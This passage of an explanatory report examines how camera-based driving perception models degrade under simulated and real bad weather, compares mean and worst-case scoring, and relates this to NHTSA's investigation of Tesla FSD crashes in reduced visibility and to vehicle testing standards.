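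SOLOFusion also has the best mCE (92.9%) of the 22 detectors with results for each corruption, but it comes 14th when they are ranked by their lowest NDS over the eight corruptions. A version of PolarFormer ranks first, with a lowest NDS of 23.4% under motion blur.

A high resilience rate, like a small accuracy drop, can result from a low clean score. A reduced version of BEVFormer that ignores earlier frames has the highest mean resilience rate in the benchmark, 76.9%. But its clean NDS is only 26.2%, so it averages about 20% under corruption, far below SOLOFusion's 34.7%.

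### Why snow and darkness do so much damage

Of the 22 detectors, 17 score lowest in snow. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance in snow and darkness to errors in estimating distance. A camera image shows an object's direction but not how far away it is, so some models estimate a distance for every pixel and use it to place the image's features on the map. If the estimate is wrong, the model can recognise a car but put it in the wrong place on the map.

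To test this, they compared the distances that one such model, BEVDepth, estimated from clean and corrupted versions of the same images. The estimates changed most in snow and darkness, where BEVDepth also kept the smallest share of its clean score (21% and 43%, respectively).

The results for the other models also fit the explanation. In snow, the 10 detectors with a separate distance-estimation step kept 14% to 31% of their clean scores, while the 12 without one kept 36% to 59%. When cameras failed, both groups kept about 65% on average. This similarity is consistent with the explanation, because a missing camera removes part of the view however a model handles distance.

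Most of the ten models that estimate distance also received smaller images, which could account for part of the gap. But two models with the same image size and no special pretraining still differed in snow. PETR's other version, which doesn't estimate distance, kept 39% of its clean score, while BEVerse's larger version, which does, kept 20%. These two also use different image networks, so the comparison supports distance estimation as an explanation but doesn't show that it caused the difference.

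Training on the corruptions can change which condition a model handles worst. When Xie and colleagues added corrupted images to the training of the full BEVFormer, its NDS in snow rose from 18.6% to 38.1%, while its clean score hardly changed. Its score with crashed cameras rose by only about one point, and its worst condition became lost frames, at 30.7%. The benchmark's creators, like those of ImageNet-C, advise against such training for models entered in it.

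### Adding a laser scanner

Many test vehicles also carry lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. BEVFusion, which uses both lidar and cameras, scores 71.4% on clean data and drops to 67.9% when the camera images are dark. A version that uses only lidar scores 69.3%, so the combined system does slightly worse with dark images than lidar does alone.

These results suggest that lidar nearly removes the worst case, but the benchmark doesn't test the combined systems in fog or snow. It corrupts only the images, and real fog and snow would also disturb the laser pulses. The combined systems' scores therefore leave out the condition that most often hurts camera-only models the most.

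In a simulated lidar fault, BEVFusion received lidar data only from the quarter of the surroundings in front of the car, and its mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%. Its NDS fell only to 33.4%, because the model was still fairly accurate in placing the few objects it found. Someone who saw only the NDS would underestimate how many objects the model had missed.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates weather that affects both sensors. Simulated rain deletes some lidar points and shifts others, and snow also adds false points. A buyer can treat a combined system's lowest score as a worst case for weather only if the tests include weather that affects both sensors.

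### What the severity tables add

A resilience rate averages over severities, as ImageNet-C's CE does. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also uses a mean over five severities as its main score for simulated rain, fog and sunlight.

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests segmentation models that mark vehicles on the bird's-eye map. The main text reports averages over three severities, and an appendix gives the results for each severity. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the marked and true vehicles overlap divided by the total area that either covers. The table shows the results for LSS, an older model that scores 33.0% on clean images.

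| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lost | 15.2% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% |
| Snow | 17.7% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| Camera crash | 14.2% | 10.4% | 5.6% | 10.1% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Brightness | 13.3% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| Noise | 10.5% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Darkness | 11.8% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

Snow has the second-highest average score of the seven corruptions. But the 4.8% score in the heaviest snow is the lowest in the table, and lower than LSS's score under any of the three kinds of attack in the same study. The average hides this because the mild first level of snow raises it. Darkness has the lowest average, so a developer who used averages to decide which corruption to work on would choose darkness over snow.

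Zhuo and colleagues' method, RESBev, predicts the current map from the previous map and the car's motion, then corrects the prediction with whatever it can match in the current images. Adding it to LSS raises the scores in snow to 28.4%, 28.3% and 28.3% at the three severities, although RESBev's training included no snow. With RESBev, all 21 of LSS's corruption scores in the table lie between 28.2% and 28.5%. The method therefore improves LSS's worst case more than its average, and leaves the model about five points below its clean score.

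The result is less impressive for SimpleBEV, a stronger model that scores 55.7% on clean images. RESBev raises its score in the heaviest snow from 12.6% to 33.8%, but its score in the lightest snow is only 33.7%. The average and worst-case scores in snow are now almost equal, but the difference between them does not show that the model still loses 22 points in even the lightest snow.

It is also unclear how well the method handles vehicles that have just come into view. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction step can't predict a car suddenly driving into the scene. For LSS, prediction alone averaged 26.7% over the five corruptions used in training, and adding the current images raised this only to 29.0%. In a harder test with 50 corrupted frames in a row, the score in snow fell only from 28.4% to 27.8%, so the system must be getting some information from the new images. But the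 paper has no separate score for newly arrived vehicles, which may be the ones that most need a quick reaction.

Some of the detection results also need confirmation. BEVFusion with RESBev scores slightly higher in fog (72.0%) than on clean images (71.7%), although fog removes information. Without RESBev, BEVFusion scores 52.8% in darkness, while Xie and colleagues measured 67.9%. Different settings for the simulated darkness may explain part of this 15-point difference.

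### Does real weather expose the same weak spots?

To compare real driving conditions, a tester needs enough photographs of each, but ordinary driving footage contains few taken in bad conditions. *ACDC* (2021) reports that only 1,346 of the 10,000 labelled images in BDD100K, a large driving collection, show fog, night, rain or snow. A model's average score on such a collection mostly measures how it performs in good conditions.

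ACDC consists entirely of street scenes in those four conditions. According to *BTSeg* (2023), it has about 1,000 photographs of each condition, each paired with a photograph of roughly the same place in clear weather. A tester can therefore score a model on each condition separately and estimate how much of a drop in its score comes from the weather instead of the location.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison between simulated corruptions and ACDC as Agnihotri and colleagues, and concludes that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That may be true for ranking models overall, but it is too optimistic for finding a model's weak spot, because the correlations for fog and night are weak.

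In a small test with real night and rain, Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a camera-based detector, only on daytime drives and tested it by day and at night. They then did the same with dry and rainy drives.

| Training and test data | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Day, tested by day | 38.7% | 30.5% |
| Day, tested at night | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Dry, tested in dry weather | 38.5% | 29.7% |
| Dry, tested in rain | 32.0% | 21.5% |

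The model performs very poorly in real darkness, as many RoboBEV models do in simulated darkness. Its NDS was 8.5% at night and 32.0% in rain, so the mean of about 20% is not close to either score. Adding simulated corruptions to the training raised the scores to 12.5% at night and 33.0% in rain. The simulations therefore partly resemble the real conditions, but the model still did far worse at night than by day.

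The night result probably exaggerates the problem for models trained on both day and night scenes. The traffic and locations may also differ between the day and night drives. The test includes no real snow, so it can't confirm that snow is the most common weakness among detectors.

Xie and colleagues also point out that their corrupted images have similar pixel brightness patterns to real ones. This is weak evidence that the simulations are realistic enough, because their own results show little connection between how much a corruption changes the pattern and how much it lowers a model's performance. Motion blur changes the pattern least but causes a large drop, while brightening changes it a lot and causes one of the smallest drops.

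*BTSeg* describes another test collection, ACG, that includes combined conditions such as rain at night, which RoboBEV doesn't test.

### A single score for safety

There is a serious case against a long table of scores by weather type. Whether the car hits someone matters most, but mAP treats a missed cyclist in the car's path the same as one moving safely away. Two proposals posted in December 2025 weight mistakes by the danger they create. The older one, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), was originally a 2020 conference paper. Its stated aim is a single number that makes systems easy to compare across road scenarios and weather conditions.

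Volk and colleagues start with standard measures of detection and tracking. For each video frame, they predict which objects could come too close to the car and estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone. The most dangerous undetected object determines a factor that multiplies the frame's score: 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In one example, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports none that aren't there, so its precision is 100%, but its safety score is zero because it misses a cyclist on a collision course.

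This weighting can change which model ranks higher. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes from Germany, Faster R-CNN has a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

The newer proposal, by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, also covers lane detection. Each object has a criticality $c$, which measures how necessary it is to notice it, and each missed object has a danger $w$, which is its criticality times the severity of a collision. Both run from 0 to 1. The object score is

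$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i\ge2} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i\ge2} c_i},$$

where the most dangerous miss counts 16 times and the second most dangerous 4 times. Suppose five objects all have a criticality of 1, and the system misses one with a danger of 0.9. The score is 1 − 14.4/23, or 0.37. With equal weights it would be 0.82. To combine this with the lane score, Gamerdinger and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Rice and colleagues' sliding scale from mean to maximum, with a power of 5, so the worse of the two scores has more influence.

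Both proposals give extra weight to the worst mistake within a frame. They could also give a better average over weather than RoboBEV does, since RoboBEV weights its eight corruptions equally, regardless of how common each condition is or how dangerous the mistakes in it are. If the test footage contained each type of weather as often as a car meets it, the mean under either proposal would reflect both frequency and danger.

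But an average safety score can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a system scores 0.85 in clear weather, rain and darkness, and 0.15 in fog, which makes up 5% of the test. Its average is 0.815. On Gamerdinger and colleagues' scale, 0.815 is "very good", with a high probability of a safe status, while 0.15 means a high risk of fatality. A second system that scores 0.79 in every condition would only be "good".

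Their own results have a similar spread over video frames. In simulated traffic scenes that each involve a collision, the combined score averages 0.55 but falls to 0.01 in the worst frame. They report both the mean and the minimum. A comparison across weather conditions should do the same, but neither paper makes one. Volk and colleagues tested without rain or snow, and Gamerdinger and colleagues used artificial sensor models instead of real detectors.

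A single score can also mix up two effects of weather. Volk and colleagues account for longer braking distances on slippery roads, so a car must detect more distant objects in time. This is sensible for judging danger, but a lower score in snow could mean either that the model missed more objects or that the same misses became more dangerous. A developer would need the detection results for snow to tell which.

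Separate scores also help an operator decide where to use a system. In the fog example, the first system is safer than the second in every condition except fog. An operator who saw only its average of 0.815 would have no reason to exclude fog, but one who knows it scores 0.15 there can exclude fog from its operational design domain, the road, weather and light conditions in which it is meant to work.

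## Crashes in poor visibility and the rules for testing vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust that involved Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses only cameras to sense the road, like most of the models in RoboBEV.

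### The investigation so far

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. It covered about 2.4 million Teslas. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3 cars.

In March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The case, now numbered EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The number of crashes had grown to nine, and NHTSA planned to look at six more recent incidents that might be related.

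In 2024, NHTSA was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to reduced visibility. It is now investigating the "degradation detection system", which should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

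Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

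Little of Tesla's side is public. It requested confidentiality for all of one reply (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025) and for data on eight reported incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Tesla has said publicly that a new way of reading the camera sensors, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the glare problem. As NHTSA describes it, that claim doesn't cover fog or dust.

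Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also defended the removal of radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he argued that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise", but conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew its camera-only system was less safe, but the document isn't public and its title is weak evidence of its findings.

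That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July with a deadline of 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document and the details of each crash. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as ongoing. By then, the press had reported no recall and no public reply from Tesla to the 24 requests.

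### What nine crashes can show

The crashes are good evidence that a camera-based system can lose its view of the road without detecting the loss in time. This is worse than poor vision alone, because the driver is supposed to take over when the cameras fail but may not know that they have.

The nine crashes are weaker evidence that FSD fails mainly in poor visibility. They all happened in a few conditions that reduce visibility, but NHTSA selected them for that reason. It counts visibility as reduced when the car "cannot clear" the cause, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. Crashes chosen this way would be glare, fog and dust cases however often FSD crashed in clear weather.

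No public document explains which scores Tesla used when it decided to release FSD, so the case does not show that an average score hid the software's weakness in poor visibility. Tesla may have tested fog separately and accepted a poor result, or it may have had too few foggy recordings to notice a problem. Its answers to NHTSA could settle this. The agency has asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects and how accurately it measures their relative speed, with separate figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility.

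The crash count doesn't give a failure rate either. Nine crashes would be 9 per million miles if FSD had driven 1 million miles in reduced visibility, but 0.09 per million if it had driven 100 million. The 3.2 million cars don't show how far FSD has driven, since some owners use it every day and others may have tried it once. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a full answer wouldn't give the crash rate in fog.

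The count of nine crashes is also uncertain and is better read as a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

### Why errors in fog do not average out within a trip

A car's cameras record a pedestrian in many video frames as the car approaches, so it usually does no harm if the vision model misses the pedestrian in one frame. The danger is that the model misses the pedestrian in every frame until it is too late to brake.

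Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames on average, and the car has ten frames in which to react. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. But suppose instead that fog makes up 5% of driving, and that the detector misses the pedestrian in 81% of foggy frames and 1% of the rest. The average is still

$$0.05 \times 81\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 5\%.$$

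In fog, the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row is $0.81^{10}$, or 12%. Over all driving, it completely misses about one pedestrian in 160. These figures assume that misses within the fog are independent, but if fog hides a pedestrian in one frame, it probably hides them in the next. In the extreme case, where each pedestrian is either visible throughout or hidden throughout, the detector completely misses 81% of pedestrians in fog.

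The same effect makes a long trip less reassuring than it seems. Let $p$ be the average miss rate, $n$ the number of frames in a trip and $\rho$ the correlation between misses in any two of its frames. The standard deviation of the trip's miss rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With no correlation between frames and 1,000 frames per trip, the standard deviation of the miss rate across trips is 0.7 percentage points, so nearly every trip would have a miss rate close to 5%. If each trip takes place either entirely in fog or entirely in clear air, the correlation in the example is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 17.4 points. Adding more frames barely reduces it, because a foggy trip has a miss rate near 81% throughout and a clear one has a miss rate near 1%.

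Foggy and clear trips average out across a large fleet, so an insurer that covers a million cars in different places can reasonably use the 5% average miss rate, provided that the misses are equally costly. But passengers in one car are on a single trip, and the average does not describe either a foggy trip or a clear one well.

### When a rare condition dominates the risk

Fog may still matter little overall if it is rare enough. Total risk depends on how much driving takes place in each condition, how often the system fails there and how much harm each failure does:

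$$R = \sum_c x_c\, f_c\, h_c.$$

Here $x_c$ is the share of miles driven in condition $c$, $f_c$ is the number of dangerous failures per million miles, and $h_c$ is the average harm per failure. This formula compares the conditions that a single model faces, unlike the break-even frequency, which compared models A and B.

Suppose a system fails once per million miles in clear weather, with a harm of 1 per failure, and fog is the only other condition. The figures in the table are invented.

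| Fog's share of miles | Failures per million miles in fog | Harm per failure in fog | Risk from fog | Risk from clear weather | Fog's share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 17% |
| 1% | 200 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 67% |

In the first row, fog causes only a sixth of the harm, even though the system is 20 times as likely to fail in fog as in clear weather and its fog result would look terrible in a list of results by condition. Cutting failures in clear weather by a quarter would prevent more harm than eliminating every failure in fog, so a developer who worked only on the worst condition would be making the wrong choice.

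In the second row, the failure rate in fog is ten times higher, and fog accounts for two-thirds of the harm although it covers only 1% of miles. At that share of miles, fog causes more than half of the harm once a foggy mile is more than 99 times as dangerous as a clear one. If fog covers 5% of miles, the threshold falls to 19 times.

The total can also hide who bears the risk. In the second row, the overall risk is 2.99 per million miles, but someone who lives in a foggy valley and drives a tenth of their miles in fog faces a risk of 20.9, seven times as high.

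Benchmark scores such as RoboBEV's can't be put directly into this formula, because a drop in score doesn't convert to a number of dangerous failures per mile. Tesla hasn't published FSD's share of mileage or failure rate in each condition, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table FSD resembles.

### What standards and test rules require

If poor performance in one condition can account for most of the risk, testing rules could require a minimum performance in each condition. The main standards and tests differ on whether they require this, and most don't specify how to combine results across conditions.

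ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Its central concept is the triggering condition, a feature of a driving scenario, such as low sun that blinds a camera, that can make the system react dangerously. Developers must evaluate known triggering conditions, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set the acceptance criteria themselves and have to justify them, since the standard doesn't prescribe an aggregate score or require a pass in every condition. This approach fits the risk formula well, but a developer could justify a weak result in fog by arguing that fog is rare, and that argument would depend on reliable data about how often vehicles encounter fog.

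ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements this approach for AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, check whether their data cover the conditions in which it will operate, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. The document also sets no universal pass mark, either overall or for individual conditions. Checking the data is useful for rare weather, since developers can't support a claim about performance in fog with a test set that contains hardly any.

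The US emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, is much closer to a worst-condition test. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, it includes pedestrian tests in daylight and in darkness, and a car must avoid hitting the test dummy in every required test, so a perfect result by day can't make up for a collision in the dark. But NHTSA doesn't run these tests when rain, fog, smoke or dust affects visibility, or by day when the car would be driving towards a low sun. These are almost exactly the conditions in the Tesla investigation. Excluding them is practical because natural fog is hard to reproduce and a legal test must treat every manufacturer alike. The rule also covers only emergency braking, so passing it wouldn't certify FSD as a whole.

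Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars star ratings, combines test scores but also sets some minimums. Its 2026 protocols group the tests into four stages, from safe driving to what happens after a crash. A car needs a minimum score in every stage to reach a given number of stars, so excellent crash protection can't make up for very poor crash avoidance. Within a stage, however, points from one test can make up for points lost in another, so a car can still receive a good rating despite a weak result in a particular night-time scenario.

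Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics, but the article doesn't require them to report a mean, a minimum or results by condition. Article 13 also requires them to tell users about known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Both articles have little direct force for cars, because the Act leaves most of its high-risk requirements for vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, which lawmakers are meant to update with those requirements in mind.

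None of the five would have required a developer to publish FSD's performance in fog or pass a fixed test in it. The American rule shows that separate pass marks can work for conditions a test track can reproduce. The ISO approach is more realistic for fog and glare, but manufacturers usually keep the results in their own files, where outsiders can't check them.

### Leaving a condition out

A manufacturer can also reduce the risk by excluding fog from the system's operational design domain. Such restrictions are a recognised way under ISO 21448 to deal with a hazard that the developer can't remove. A daytime restriction is easy to enforce with a clock, but a fog restriction works only if the car can detect fog early enough for the driver to take over.

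Let $d$ be the share of foggy miles on which the system recognises the fog and hands over in time. The risk that remains in fog is

$$x_{\text{fog}}\left[d\, f_{\text{driver}} + (1-d)\, f_{\text{system}}\right],$$

with a harm of 1 per failure. Take the second row of the table, where fog covers 1% of miles and the system fails 200 times per million miles. Suppose a human driver in the same fog would fail 50 times. If the system recognises 90% of the fog, the risk from fog drops from 2.00 to 0.65. If it recognises half, the risk drops only to 1.25. And if the driver would do no better than the system, the exclusion doesn't reduce the risk at all, however good the detection.

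A detector that recognises a hazard too late to prevent a crash is treated here as having missed it. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. If the driver needs five seconds to take over and fog limits visibility to 100 metres, the alert has to come before an obstacle is visible, so the fog itself must trigger it. A test that credits the detector for any alert before impact would give it a good score even when the alert came too late to help. This is why NHTSA has asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it takes to alert the driver.

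Earlier alerts usually mean more false ones. Suppose 1% of miles are foggy, and the detector reports fog on 90% of those miles but also on 2% of clear ones. It would report fog correctly on 0.9% of all miles and falsely on 1.98%. More than two-thirds of the alerts, by distance, would be wrong, and drivers might start to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts, but the detector would miss more fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct and false detections, and for any trade-offs that resulted from the company's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

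The strength of the alert also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. The change alone doesn't show that drivers responded more slowly.

The cameras also have to detect when their own view is impaired. The fog that hides a stopped car also removes detail that software could use to estimate visibility. An independent sensor such as radar could reveal an object that the cameras miss, though Musk objects that conflicting signals can make the combined system worse. The threshold for detecting impairment is also hard to set. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, even the lightest snow reduced LSS's score by almost half, so for a model like that, a detector that responded only to heavy snow would leave much of the weakness unaddressed.

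Finally, drivers need to know about the exclusion and take it seriously. NHTSA's letter includes a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one in which Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency has asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes either statement has little reason to take over when fog appears and will depend entirely on the alert.
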